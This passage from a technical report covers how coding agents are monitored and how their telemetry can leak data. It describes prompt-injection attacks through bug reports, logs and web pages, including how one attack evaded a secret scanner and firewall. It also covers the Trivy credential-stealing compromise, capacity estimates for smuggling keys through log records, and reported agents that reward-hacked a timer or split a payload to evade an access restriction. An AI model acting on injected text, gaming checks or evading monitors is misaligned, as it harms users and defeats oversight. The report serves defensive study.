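Coding agents may face a similar problem with environment variables, because many programs use one to set where they send telemetry. Datadog Security Labs examined how a software project can run code on a developer's computer once the developer tells a coding agent to trust the project, even before she types a prompt. Environment variables are one route. Datadog argues that a list of forbidden variables "will always be incomplete", since any program can give a new variable a special meaning. It is safer to list the few settings a project may change and leave the telemetry address off that list.

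### Instructions that misuse a permitted channel

An attacker can also make the agent send the data. In a prompt injection attack, the attacker places instructions in text the agent will read, such as a web page or bug report, and the agent follows them as though they came from its user.

Shah (2026), in *LogJack*, cites a study of this kind called Log-To-Leak, which concerns agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. According to Shah, it shows that injected instructions can force an agent to send data out through a logging tool. He cites no success rate, so we can't tell from his summary how often the attack works.

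An agent reads text from an attacker that tells it to log the session. The agent calls the logging tool and includes the user's question or the contents of a file as an argument, which sends that data to whoever runs the tool. If the attacker runs it, the data has left the organisation, but if the organisation runs it, the attacker also needs access to the log. In either case, a reviewer could easily overlook the call, because agents often have a legitimate reason to log their work.

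Techzine describes a related attack on Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, in which a researcher named Guan got past three protections. Guan hid instructions in a bug report, using a comment that the agent could read but people could not see. For the attack to work, a developer only had to assign the bug to Copilot.

GitHub had removed sensitive variables from the process where Copilot ran commands, but the program that started that process still held them, and the agent could read them there. GitHub also scanned outgoing text for secrets, but the agent encoded the credentials in a form the scanner did not recognise. A firewall restricted outgoing connections but had to let Copilot save code to GitHub, so the agent sent the credentials out as an ordinary code change.

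A researcher demonstrated the attack, which exposed four credentials. GitHub initially called the problem a known limitation of its design but later paid a $500 reward for the finding. The firewall's failure matters most for monitoring systems, because a telemetry collector that the agent can write to is a similar permitted channel through which data can leave. Keeping the credentials out of the agent's reach would have protected them even with the channel used in the attack open.

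### Compromised security tools

Security software often has broad access to files and credentials, so an attacker who takes control of it gets the same access. This happened in March 2026 to Trivy, a free scanner that many software teams run automatically to check their code for known vulnerabilities. Trivy does not monitor AI agents, but like a monitoring client, it runs inside the environment it protects, and its users tend to trust its updates.

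GCVE's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain was briefly compromised* (2026) reproduces the maintainers' advisory, which confirms the attack. On 19 March, an attacker used stolen credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy, 0.69.4. The attacker also altered two add-ons that teams use to run Trivy on GitHub, redirecting 76 of the 77 version labels in one of them to malicious code. Three days later, the attacker published two more malicious versions on Docker Hub, a site for distributing packaged software.

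The malicious code in the main add-on ran before the real scan. It searched the computer's memory and more than 50 locations on disk for credentials, including .env files, then encrypted what it found and sent it to the attacker. If the transfer failed and the code had a suitable GitHub token, it created a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. An alert for new public repositories could have caught both these uploads and many of the PixelLeak screenshots if it also covered employees' personal accounts.

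This was the second attack on Trivy within three weeks. StepSecurity's *Trivy Compromised a Second Time* traces the first to 28 February, when an attacker took over the project's repository. The maintainers then replaced their credentials but did not cancel all the old ones at the same time. They believe the attacker may have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials over the following days.

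The malicious versions were available for about three to twelve hours, depending on the component. OSV's *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), a record in another database of software flaws, gives the incident a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. The number of organisations that lost data is much less certain. The maintainers sensibly told users to treat every credential within reach of a malicious version as exposed, but this does not establish that the attacker took them all.

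daily.dev, a news aggregator for developers, reports that 45 of 767 public repositories in one analysis had run the malicious code, and that 5 of these had directly exposed custom credentials, such as keys for AWS. Its summary does not explain how the analysts chose the repositories, so the 6% that ran the code is a poor guide to the rate among all Trivy users. The Apache Software Foundation's *Trivy Security Incident* (2026) reports that a small number of the foundation's projects used the affected add-on. It describes code that could have stolen their credentials, not a confirmed theft.

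Users who had specified a safe commit hash for the main add-on, rather than a version label, generally avoided the attack. Someone with control of the repository could point a label such as "0.34.2" at different code. A commit hash is an identifier calculated from the code itself, so it cannot be moved in this way. But some older commits of the main add-on fetched the second add-on by its label, so users who had specified those commits could still receive malicious code. Organisations should therefore check what a tool downloads as well as the tool itself.

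The maintainers removed the malicious versions and named safe ones. GitLab's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026), another record of the Trivy attack, also links to accounts of a supply-chain attack on LiteLLM in the same month. That attack was separate from LiteLLM's logging error, and a customer who fixed one would not necessarily have fixed the other.

### Logs that steer the systems reading them

Logs can also carry instructions from an attacker to an AI system that reads them. Suppose a customer types instructions into a web form, causing the application to fail. The application will often record the customer's text in its error log. If the company then asks an AI agent to read the log and fix the problem, the instructions reach an agent that may have permission to change the company's systems.

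In April 2026, Shah tested how often this works. His benchmark, LogJack, contains 42 test texts placed in realistic cloud logs and reports. 32 of them contain an injected command, and the other 10 are harmless, for comparison. Shah gave eight AI models tools for reading the logs and running commands, and tried each text five times on each model, for a total of 160 attack trials and 50 harmless trials per model. The test program intercepted the commands before they ran.

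The table shows the results when Shah told the models they could investigate and fix problems. A command counted as dangerous if, for example, it changed access permissions or downloaded and ran a program.

| Model | Attack trials with the exact injected command | Attack trials with any dangerous command | Harmless trials with any dangerous command |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 99.4% | 44% |
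| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 88.1% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 62.5% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 41.2% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 57.5% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 42.5% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 15.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the exact injected command, but it issued other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the harmless trials, so the injected text seems to have influenced it less directly. Claude Opus 4.6 issued dangerous commands about as often in harmless trials as in attack trials, so its overall rate may mostly reflect a general readiness to make changes. However, it copied the attacker's exact command in 8.8% of the attack trials.

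Recognising an attack did not always stop a model from acting on it. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro noticed that a command was suspicious and removed an address that would have received stolen data. It then issued the rest of the command, which changed a setting in the company's live system.

Telling the models to report their findings without applying any fixes worked much better. Every model except Llama then issued the exact injected commands in less than 2% of trials, while Llama still issued them in 30%. Commercial filters helped little. Microsoft's detected 1 of the 32 attacks, Google's detected none, and Amazon's did not inspect the results of tool calls. The filters did detect the same instructions outside a log, so the surrounding timestamps and error messages seem to have disguised them.

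Shah wrote all the attacks himself and classified dangerous commands with pattern rules he had not validated. His test agents could issue any command, whereas a real debugging agent may have fewer permissions. Several of the models have successors, so the exact rates will soon be out of date. Even so, the rates varied widely between models, so a buyer cannot assume that one agent will resist such attacks because another does.

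The same problem affects AI systems that only analyse logs. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, tested three commercial models on 12,847 log entries, of which 2,569 contained attacks. The attacks tried to hide suspicious activity, raise false alarms, extract information or take over the model's answer. They succeeded 83.4% of the time on average. Attacks that split an instruction across several log entries, to evade filters that examine one entry at a time, succeeded 76.4% of the time. Combining input filtering, stronger model instructions and output checks reduced successful attacks by 90.4%, but 8.4% of attacks still succeeded.

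An outsider can sometimes write to an application's logs without making the application fail. Sentry, a service that collects error reports, gives each application an address for sending them, and developers often include this address in public web pages. VPNCentral's *Agentjacking Attack Can Trick AI Coding Agents Into Running Hacker-Controlled Code* describes an attack that reaches coding agents through Sentry's error reports. Sentry called the problem "technically not defensible" and left it to the companies that make the models. VPNCentral advises organisations to treat all telemetry from outside as untrusted and to require human approval before an agent runs commands.

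An AI monitor faces this risk whenever it reads a transcript that includes web pages, emails or files from strangers. If the monitor can browse the web, post messages or run commands, injected text might make it leak the transcript. If the monitor can only return a score, injected text might still make it miss a theft, but the monitor cannot send the transcript to anyone.

The table matches each mechanism to the control that would have limited it most, along with a weakness that the control leaves open.

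| Mechanism | Cases | Control | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging error | LiteLLM | A closed schema for the results of safety checks | Older logs still contain the credentials |
| Open store | DeepSeek | A password, and no connection to the public internet | Anyone with a stolen login can still read the data |
| Stolen login or breached vendor | LangSmith Studio, Braintrust | Logins that expire quickly; a separate provider key with a low spending limit | The attacker can act until the login expires or someone cancels the key |
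| Evidence for human reviewers | PixelLeak | A private place for images, and agent credentials that cannot create public repositories | The agent may upload images to another site |
| Redirected telemetry | LangSmith's software library | An address that only administrators can set, and a firewall that allows no other | Data can still leave through the approved collector |
| Injected instructions | Log-To-Leak, Copilot | A short list of approved logging tools, and no credentials within the agent's reach | The agent can still leak files that it needs for its task |
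| Compromised security tool | Trivy | Exact versions specified by commit hash, and few credentials within the tool's reach | The chosen version may itself be malicious |
| Logs that steer AI systems | LogJack, Sentry error reports | A monitor without tools, and human approval before an agent changes anything | Injected text may still persuade the monitor to miss an attack |

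## How much a monitor needs to see

Most of the leaks described above would have done less damage if the logs had held less text. But a monitor meant to catch an agent that deliberately does bad work may need to see the agent's reasoning as well as its commands, and even both may not be enough.

### The case for sending everything

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes how OpenAI monitors the coding agents its own staff use. The monitor, which runs on GPT-5.4 Thinking, receives the whole conversation, including the agent's reasoning, its tool calls and their results. It covers more than 99.9% of this traffic and reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end.

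Human reviewers see far less. OpenAI shows them only the interactions that look problematic, and argues that this limits how much of the record people read. Over five months, the monitor examined tens of millions of sessions and raised moderate-severity alerts on about 1,000 conversations, or at most about one session in 10,000. Many of those conversations were deliberate tests by OpenAI's staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity level. Tarre gives no figure for lower-severity alerts.

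OpenAI's privacy argument holds for human readers, but the monitor still receives every password in every session. This matters less for OpenAI than for most companies because OpenAI runs the monitoring model itself. A bank that sent similar transcripts to OpenAI would be sharing them with an outside company.

OpenAI says the monitor flagged every interaction that employees independently reported, along with others that nobody reported. But employees can only report what they notice, and OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in real traffic. Tarre also doesn't mention any comparison with a monitor that received less content. Full content was evidently useful to OpenAI, but the monitor may not have needed all of it.

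METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has tested what happens when a monitor sees less. In October 2025 it published MALT, a collection of 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. MALT mainly covers two kinds of misbehaviour, reward hacking and sandbagging. An agent reward hacks when it gets a good score without doing the task as intended, for example by tampering with the scoring program. It sandbags when it deliberately performs worse than it could. METR asked several AI models to score human-checked transcripts for each behaviour.

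METR reports the results as AUROC, the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen bad transcript higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. The best monitors reached 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. When METR set the threshold so that 5% of harmless transcripts triggered an alert, the best monitors caught 87% of reward hacking and 78% of sandbagging.

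METR chose a false-alarm rate of 5% because its researchers could check that many false alarms by hand. At a company with 10,000 harmless sessions a day, the same rate would send 500 of them to human reviewers. False alarms therefore expose data to reviewers even if the monitoring system never leaks.

METR then hid the agents' reasoning from the monitors. This made little difference to detecting reward hacking, probably because the cheating usually appears in the code the agent writes. It made sandbagging harder to detect, since an agent that decides to give a wrong answer may reveal the decision only in its reasoning. Both results are tentative, because few of the reward-hacking transcripts had visible reasoning and most of the sandbagging came from a model that METR had told to sandbag.

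METR also warns that real sandbagging might look harmless in any single transcript and become visible only when someone compares a model's performance across many tasks. That comparison might need only the scores, in which case seeing more tasks would help more than seeing each task in more detail.

Even a monitor with the full text can miss something obvious. In one MALT transcript, the agent had to make a program run faster. Instead, it altered the clock so the program would appear to run 1,000 times faster, and explained the trick in a code comment. OpenAI's o4-mini read the transcript, gave it a suspicion score of 0 and wrote that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

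### What later tests add

Later work makes it less clear how much an agent's reasoning helps a monitor. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined MALT with other collections of reward hacking and tested several monitors with and without the agents' reasoning. Removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's score from 0.977 to 0.950, left GPT-5 Nano's at 0.816, and raised the score of a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-4B, from 0.779 to 0.849. Perhaps the small model lost track of the evidence in the longer text. Monitors given only the reasoning, without the rest of the transcript, scored much lower, between 0.588 and 0.655.

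These results broadly agree with METR's on reward hacking. They provide little evidence about sandbagging, because Quan and colleagues did not separately report how hiding the reasoning affected its detection. Among the monitors tested on every source, the four strongest were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on MALT and TRACE, another collection of long coding sessions, than on the other sources. A monitor's average accuracy may therefore overstate how well it will do with real agents.

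Two other papers support sending monitors more data. In *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), monitors that saw only actions did much worse than monitors that saw reasoning. The study monitored two small models of an unusual design, so the result may not apply to large commercial agents. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) concludes from its benchmark, HackBench, that current research agents are not good enough at locating reward hacks. If a monitor can't point to the offending step, a human reviewer will probably have to read much more of the session.

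### A monitor that prevents leaks

A monitor that reads content can also stop an agent from leaking it. *AgentPrivArena* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) tested five AI models on 389 tasks involving private records, such as answering a colleague's question about a patient. The agents used real email, chat and calendar software filled with invented data. With no protection, they disclosed at least one protected fact in 46.8% of tasks on average. A general instruction to respect privacy reduced this only to 43.0%.

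Wang and Zhang then added a two-step auditing system. After the agent reads records, an AI model called the extractor lists the facts in them, noting whom each fact concerns, where it came from and who is supposed to receive it. Before the agent sends or posts anything, an arbiter checks the draft against this list. It can allow a fact, require vaguer wording or block it. The organisation chooses the test that the arbiter applies to each fact.

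| Criterion | Question about each fact | Tasks with a leak | Helpfulness (0 to 3) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| No auditing | None | 46.8% | 2.60 |
| Personal data | Does it identify someone other than the user? | 26.5% | 2.55 |
| Data minimisation | Does the task require it? | 19.7% | 2.59 |
| Contextual integrity | Is it appropriate for this recipient, channel and purpose? | 17.8% | 2.59 |

Average helpfulness barely changed, though the number of tokens (the units of text that models process) roughly doubled. In some tasks, helpfulness fell much more. In one, a colleague asked about a patient's appointment in a public team channel. The arbiter rejected a draft that mentioned ongoing care, and then one that only confirmed the appointment was on the schedule for the following Thursday. The agent finally told the colleague to ask privately. The judges found no leak and gave the reply 0 for helpfulness.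 Scores of 0 were no more common with auditing under contextual integrity (11.1% of replies) than without it (12.4%).

The main weakness was the extractor. Under the contextual integrity criterion, it missed 29.5% of the protected facts that the agents read, and the arbiter could not protect facts missing from the list. All the scores come from AI judges, and no human has checked them yet. If the auditing itself fails, the system lets the agent's message through, so Wang and Zhang advise against relying on the system to stop an attacker who can make the auditing fail.

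The auditor must also read every private record that the agent opens. It then condenses the sensitive facts into a list, which would be easier for a thief to use than a long transcript. If an outside company runs the auditor, the organisation must share its private data with that company to reduce leaks to the wrong recipients. This may still be worthwhile for medical or payroll records, but it strengthens the case for running the auditor in-house.

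### The case for sending less

A monitor can enforce many rules without seeing any text from the session. It needs only the name of the operation to enforce a rule that agents may not create public repositories, and that rule would have stopped the agent in Glow's Minesweeper experiment. It needs only the destination to check that agents contact only approved addresses. If a rule allows one particular agent to change the live system, the monitor needs only the agent's identity and permissions.

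The destination of an agent's network requests can reveal more than its reply. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages that contained hidden instructions to send an API key to an attacker. The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs. In 95% of these successful attacks, its final reply looked harmless, so a monitor that checked only the reply would have missed nearly all of them.

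The evidence was in the network traffic, but the experiment doesn't quite prove that a network monitor would have found it. Lan and colleagues counted successful attacks from the attacker's own server records. A real company would not have those records and would have to pick out one bad request among all the legitimate ones. Allowing requests only to approved destinations avoids this difficulty, and it blocked every attempt in a separate test of 30 runs. Telling the agent never to follow instructions from web pages still let two-thirds of the attacks through.

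Lan and colleagues' test favoured the attacker, because they used one small model and put the key directly in its context. But the attacker's address was obviously foreign to the company, which made the attack easy to block with the list of approved destinations. The list would not have stopped the attack on Copilot described earlier, in which the stolen credentials left through GitHub, an approved service.

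A monitor has to read a little text to make some decisions. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent work without asking the user to approve each command. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, fixed rules allow most actions, including file reads and edits inside the project, and a classifier decides the rest. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because they might persuade the classifier to approve something dangerous, and removes tool results because they might contain an attacker's instructions.

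Restoring that text made the classifier worse at judging overeager actions, in which an agent trying to help does more than the user authorised. With the user's messages removed as well, the classifier missed the fewest dangers but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. The user's request therefore seems worth sending to a monitor even when much of the transcript is not.

In a test of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user, so more tool output might not have helped. It would help in other cases, such as when a user says "cancel my job" and the agent cancels job abc123. Without it, the classifier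 can't tell whether the agent looked up that name or invented it.

This reduced input is now widely used. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026 (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). But the reduction is better evidence about accuracy than about privacy, because commands can contain passwords, and Anthropic scans tool results separately for injected instructions, so the system as a whole still reads those results.

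### Staged review

Staged review starts with metadata or a short excerpt and sends fuller content only when something is flagged. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 tool calls in a day:

1. A program on the developer's machine checks the tool, destination and permission for each call. Its rules settle 9,000 calls, and no text from the session leaves the machine for those.
2. For the other 1,000 calls, the program sends an AI grader a short excerpt, containing the command and the developer's request. The grader settles 900.
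3. For the last 100, the program sends fuller context, such as the preceding steps and their results. A stronger grader or a person decides.

The program releases fuller context for only 1% of the calls in this invented example, but it could expose a much larger share of sessions. If the calls come from 200 sessions of 50 calls each, and the 100 difficult calls are all in different sessions, sending whole transcripts at the third stage would expose half of all sessions. The program should therefore start by sending the steps relevant to the decision, and send more only if the grader still can't decide.

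The second stage depends on well-chosen excerpts. Quan and colleagues had Qwen 3.5 Flash quote the suspicious parts of each transcript and then judge only the quotations. It scored 0.958, close to its 0.977 with full transcripts. When the weaker GPT-5 Nano chose the quotations, Qwen's score fell to 0.879. Using excerpts protects data only if the program that chooses them runs somewhere the organisation trusts with the whole transcript. A small local model could meet that condition, but it may choose poor excerpts.

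Monitoring in several stages may not reduce data exposure. Auto mode's classifier first gives a quick yes or no, then reasons carefully about anything it flagged. This saves computing power but doesn't limit what the classifier sees, because both stages read the same text. Watcher's first two AI graders work similarly, though its Deep Review normally reads the full transcript only after a high score.

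Adding a stage can also make a monitor miss more dangerous actions. The first stage of auto mode wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless calls and missed 6.6% of overeager actions. With the second stage, false alarms fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. If a system sent flagged calls to people, the second stage would spare many harmless sessions from human review but miss more of the dangerous ones.

### Harm spread over many steps

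Staged review can fail completely if no single step looks suspicious. An agent might open a customer list, copy it into a file of test data and save that file to a repository that outside contractors can read. Each step is routine, so the rules could approve all three without sending any to a grader.

OpenAI saw a real agent do something similar. According to Tarre, after an "Access is denied" error, the agent tried to get around the restriction by building a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked obviously wrong. It later switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI's monitor had the whole conversation and could connect the steps, but a monitor that saw only one call at a time might have missed the connection.

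One remedy is to review whole sessions periodically on the local machine. A model there could read each complete transcript overnight and send out only a session number and a score. The model would have the context to connect the steps, and no other company would receive the transcript. The review would usually come too late to prevent the harm, but the organisation could still replace a stolen password or close a repository.

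A model small enough to run on a developer's machine will probably miss more than a larger one. With full transcripts, Qwen3.5-4B scored 0.779, while Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.962 on nearly the same examples. Additional training can help, but not always. Quan and colleagues trained the small model on other collections and raised its score on MALT from 0.881 to 0.937, but the same method lowered its score on another unfamiliar collection from 0.869 to 0.729. A company should therefore test a local reviewer on sessions like its own. It could also run a larger model on its own servers.

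A monitor can catch some of these cases by counting actions, without reading any text. In auto mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user after the classifier has refused three actions in a row or 20 in one session. A company could also count the files an agent opens or the amount of data it sends. Counts would catch an agent that keeps testing a restriction, but probably not the one that copied a single customer list.

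For each threat, the table lists the least data that is likely to be enough for a monitor to detect it. The rows on unapproved addresses, overeager actions, reward hacking and sandbagging are based on the experiments above, while the others rely more on reasoning about where the evidence would appear.

| Threat | Least data likely to be enough | When the monitor needs more |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with an unapproved address | Destination | An attacker may be using an approved service |
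| Use of a forbidden tool | Tool name and permission | The agent can do the same thing through a general command line |
| Destructive or overeager action | The command and the user's messages | It is unclear how the agent chose its target |
| Private facts sent to the wrong person | The draft, its recipient and the purpose of the task | The monitor needs the original records to recognise a private fact |
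| Theft through an approved service | Destination and the outgoing text | The text is encoded, or its source is unclear |
| Reward hacking | The task, and the agent's code and commands | The cheating depends on a file or result that the monitor has not seen |
| Sandbagging | The transcript with reasoning, and results across many tasks | Even this may not be enough |
| Harm spread over many steps | Counts for the whole session, and a local review of the full transcript | The harm extends over several sessions |

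## Choosing which fields may leave the machine

A monitor can catch several kinds of misbehaviour with only a tool name, a destination or a count. The organisation still has to make sure that the program on the developer's machine sends only those fields. It can do this by listing either the fields to send or the fields to block.

### Permitted fields and forbidden fields

The two lists can have the same effect when they are first written, but once the software changes, a forbidden list lets each new field leave the machine until someone notices it and adds it to the list, while a permitted list keeps the field private until someone approves it. Omissions from a permitted list are also easier to catch, because a chart goes blank and the monitoring team finds out, whereas an omission from a forbidden list leaks data, probably without anyone noticing.

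A rule that deletes named fields can miss a field added by a software update. Claude Code, for example, exports each prompt in a field called `prompt` when a company turns on prompt logging. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring usage*, version 2.1.287 added a second field, `prompt_text`, with the same contents, because some databases could lose the first. Suppose a company kept prompts in its own security database but had its collector delete the `prompt` field from the copy it sent to a vendor. After the update, the vendor would have started receiving prompts in `prompt_text`. Anthropic tells administrators to name both fields in any such rule, but a list of permitted fields would have excluded the new one even if nobody had read the documentation.

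Approving field names is not enough if a field can hold any text. Version 2.1.283 of Claude Code expanded the setting that records tool output to include web pages and the results of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol. A company that had approved tool output when it meant files and commands would now be exporting much more. A closed schema, which LiteLLM's log lacked, prevents this by fixing both the field names and the values each field can take.

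The tianpan.co blog post *The AI Observability Leak* suggests a less strict scheme, in which an organisation sends some fields unchanged, hashes or redacts others before sending them, and never sends the rest. Its most useful rule is that the program redacts any field nobody has classified. Dropping such a field would be safer still, because a redaction program can miss a secret it does not recognise.

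Claude Code's telemetry includes something close to a closed schema. Administrators can have each machine report which company policy it is running. Claude Code then exports only the settings its schema declares. With two exceptions, it sends numbers, on/off values and choices from a fixed list unchanged. It replaces almost all other text with "[REDACTED]". But it doesn't redact the names of environment variables and plugins, so a variable called ACME_MERGER_KEY would reveal the merger even though the key itself stayed secret.

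### One tool call, in full and reduced

In the MySQL command from the Watcher example, the agent typed the database password after -p. With all its content settings on, Claude Code could export most of the command's full record, shown below. The risk score and its explanation come from a grader on the developer's machine, and the values are invented.

| Field | Full record | Reduced record | Reason |
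|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Bash | Shell | Shows whether the agent used a forbidden tool |
| Decision | Accepted under a rule in the company's settings | Allowed | Shows whether anything stopped the call |
| Risk score | 8, with a written explanation | 8 | Tells reviewers which sessions to look at |
| Duration | 1,840 milliseconds | 1 to 5 seconds | May reveal a stuck command or a bulk copy |
| Command | mysql -h orders-db -u reports -p[password] | Omitted | Contains the password |
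| Output | 212 orders with names and addresses | Omitted | Contains customers' data |
| Output size | 48,213 bytes | Omitted | An exact size can identify a known file |
| Folder | /home/maria/acme-merger | Omitted | Names a confidential project |
| Developer | maria@example.com | Omitted | The organisation can look her up if it needs to |
| Time | 09:14:32.418 | Omitted | The collector adds the hour |

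The reduced record has four fields. The tool field holds one of 30 names, including "other", which is used for newly installed tools so that the record does not reveal their names. The decision is "allowed", "blocked" or "asked the developer". The score runs from 1 to 10, and the duration falls into one of eight bands. Duration is the hardest field to justify keeping, and a company that never uses it should drop it.

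The collector also adds a random session number. Without one, the monitor couldn't distinguish twenty refused commands in one session from twenty spread across the company. The list that matches session numbers to developers stays inside the organisation.

Some companies will want a fifth field for the destination. The program on the machine can compare the address with the approved list and send only "approved", "unapproved" or "none", which is enough to raise an alarm without naming a client.

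A reviewer who sees only a score of 8 has to request the command and its context, as in any staged review. The machine must therefore keep the transcript long enough for her to do so.

### What current products record by default

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, and both Claude Code and Codex can export data in them. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, still in "Development" status, classes instructions, user messages and model outputs as sensitive. Under these conventions, software should not capture such content by default but should let users opt in. A tool's name is a recommended field, while its arguments and results are opt-in.

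For production systems with sensitive data, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content elsewhere and putting only a reference in the trace, so that fewer people can open the content. However, the function that uploads the content is supposed to work independently of the opt-in settings, so an administrator who checked only those settings could wrongly conclude that the software was capturing no content.

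Claude Code follows the advice closely. It exports nothing to a company's collector until someone turns telemetry on, and it then sends the length of each prompt and reply but not the text. Four settings add content:

- OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS adds prompts. It also adds the agent's replies, unless the administrator sets OTEL_LOG_ASSISTANT_RESPONSES to 0.
- OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS adds commands, file paths and other arguments.
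- OTEL_LOG_TOOL_CONTENT adds file contents and tool output to traces.
- OTEL_LOG_RAW_API_BODIES adds the whole conversation.

A code repository cannot switch on these four settings, because Claude Code ignores them in project files. Even with all four off, the telemetry includes the email address of a developer signed in with a Claude account, and the event for a failed model request includes a free-text error message.

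Codex is less consistent. According to OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*, it also exports nothing to a company's collector by default, and it leaves out prompts unless log_user_prompt is true. But the event for each finished tool call includes a snippet of the output. If the agent has just opened a .env file, that snippet could contain a password, even with prompt logging off. Codex also sends anonymous usage statistics to OpenAI unless the user sets "enabled" to false under "analytics". These statistics include the names of tools but not the commands. One counts how often each skill is used, so a company that names its skills after confidential projects should check whether the count includes skill names.

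Lin's *feat(otel): safe tracing*, a March 2026 note on a change to Codex's code, explains why Codex now treats logs and traces differently. OpenAI's security staff wanted logs with full content, including tool arguments and output, while its engineers wanted traces that would show why a request was slow. Both came from one stream of events, so an employee who turned on traces could send prompts and tool output to people who only needed timings. Codex now writes two versions of an event that contains such content, and the trace version keeps little more than durations, sizes, counts and status. Other companies could also give each group of readers its own list of fields.

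Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, is more permissive. According to Google's 2025 documentation, telemetry was off by default, but once a user turned it on, it included prompts unless the user also set logPrompts to false.

GitLab's *LLM logging* tells the company's programmers that user inputs and complete prompts "must not be logged unless explicitly permitted". The setting expanded_ai_logging gives that permission on GitLab.com, and enabled_instance_verbose_ai_logs gives it for customers who run GitLab themselves. When the setting is off, the logging function keeps only the required fields. The rule depends on each programmer calling the right function and marking sensitive fields as optional, so it resembles a list of permitted fields but cannot enforce one.

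| Software | On by default? | Content once it is on | Setting that changes this |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry's conventions | Depends on the product | None | Opt-in fields for messages, tool arguments and results |
| Claude Code | No | No prompts, replies or tool content | The four settings listed above |
| Codex | No | Snippets of tool output | log_user_prompt adds prompts |
| Gemini CLI (2025) | No | Prompts | logPrompts = false removes them |
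| GitLab's AI features | Yes, in GitLab's own logs | Obligatory fields only | expanded_ai_logging, or enabled_instance_verbose_ai_logs |

These defaults mostly protect companies that don't monitor their agents. Anthropic's sample configuration for sending events to a security team turns on full tool details. The sample in OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* sets log_user_prompt to true. Both choices are reasonable for investigating incidents, but an administrator who copies either sample reverses the default, perhaps without noticing.

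### How much a closed schema can carry

The reduced record above can take 30 × 3 × 10 × 8 = 7,200 different forms, so it can carry at most log₂ 7,200 ≈ 12.8 bits of information. A 4-kilobyte text field can carry 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 bits, over 2,500 times as much.

For accidental leaks, even this comparison understates the benefit, because nobody encodes a password in a series of duration bands by mistake.

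A deliberate leak is harder to rule out, because small amounts add up. At 12.8 bits per record, a 256-bit key fits in 20 records. If a session contains 50 tool calls, an agent produces 300 records in six sessions, which can carry about 3,800 bits, or fifteen keys in theory.

A real agent would struggle to reach this upper limit. The calculation assumes that every combination of values is equally likely and that the agent fully controls all four fields. In practice, the agent has to use the tools its task requires, and a program outside its control should fill in the decision and the score.

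The organisation can also lower the limit on how much data could leak by having the machine send one summary per session in the same format. Six sessions would then produce six records carrying at most 77 bits in total, too few for a single 256-bit key. Including exact times would raise that limit. An hour contains 3.6 million milliseconds, so a timestamp of that precision could carry almost 22 bits, more than the other four fields together, which is a good reason for the collector to record only the hour.

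A fixed format can reveal much less than its size allows if the task alone determines the right message. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages*, Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) had a small language model read 64 invented incident records and tell another program which of 16 routes each incident should take. The records also contained administrative details that the other program did not need, including a private yes-or-no attribute. For each route, the attribute was "yes" in half the records and "no" in the other half.

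A filter then replaced each message with one of 17 fixed strings, one for each route and one for a rejection. Seventeen strings can carry log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits, more than enough to reveal a yes-or-no attribute. But when the route is correct, the string depends only on the route, so only mistakes can reveal anything about the attribute. Pandey and colleagues prove that, for an evenly split attribute like this one, the information in bits is at most twice the error rate. In their test, 115 of 8,192 messages (1.40%) failed to give the right route, which limits the leak to 0.028 of a possible 1 bit. Someone who saw the string could have guessed the attribute correctly at most 51.4% of the time.

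The filter did not change the receiving program's decision in any of the 57,344 comparisons. The limit also holds however the sender behaves, as long as the sender cannot tamper with the filter. Pandey and colleagues also show that watching messages alone cannot certify that nothing leaks, which favours restricting the format over inspecting whatever the agent sends.

The experiment used one small model on one artificial task, and the 0.028 bits is a limit calculated from the error rate, not a measured leak. The result also carries over only partly to a monitor. Each incident in the experiment had one correct route, but an agent's choice of tools may properly depend on private material. For example, whether an agent sends an email may depend on whether an invoice in a customer's file is unpaid. The limit of 12.8 bits per record therefore still applies to the monitor's records, but the 0.028-bit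 limit does not.

### What metadata still reveals

Metadata can reveal a secret to someone who knows the context, even if no agent is trying to leak anything. *Security Event Framework for AI Systems* (Iqbal, 2025), a proposed standard that has since expired, recommends that monitors capture metadata but not the content of conversations. Its appendix happens to show how revealing metadata can be.

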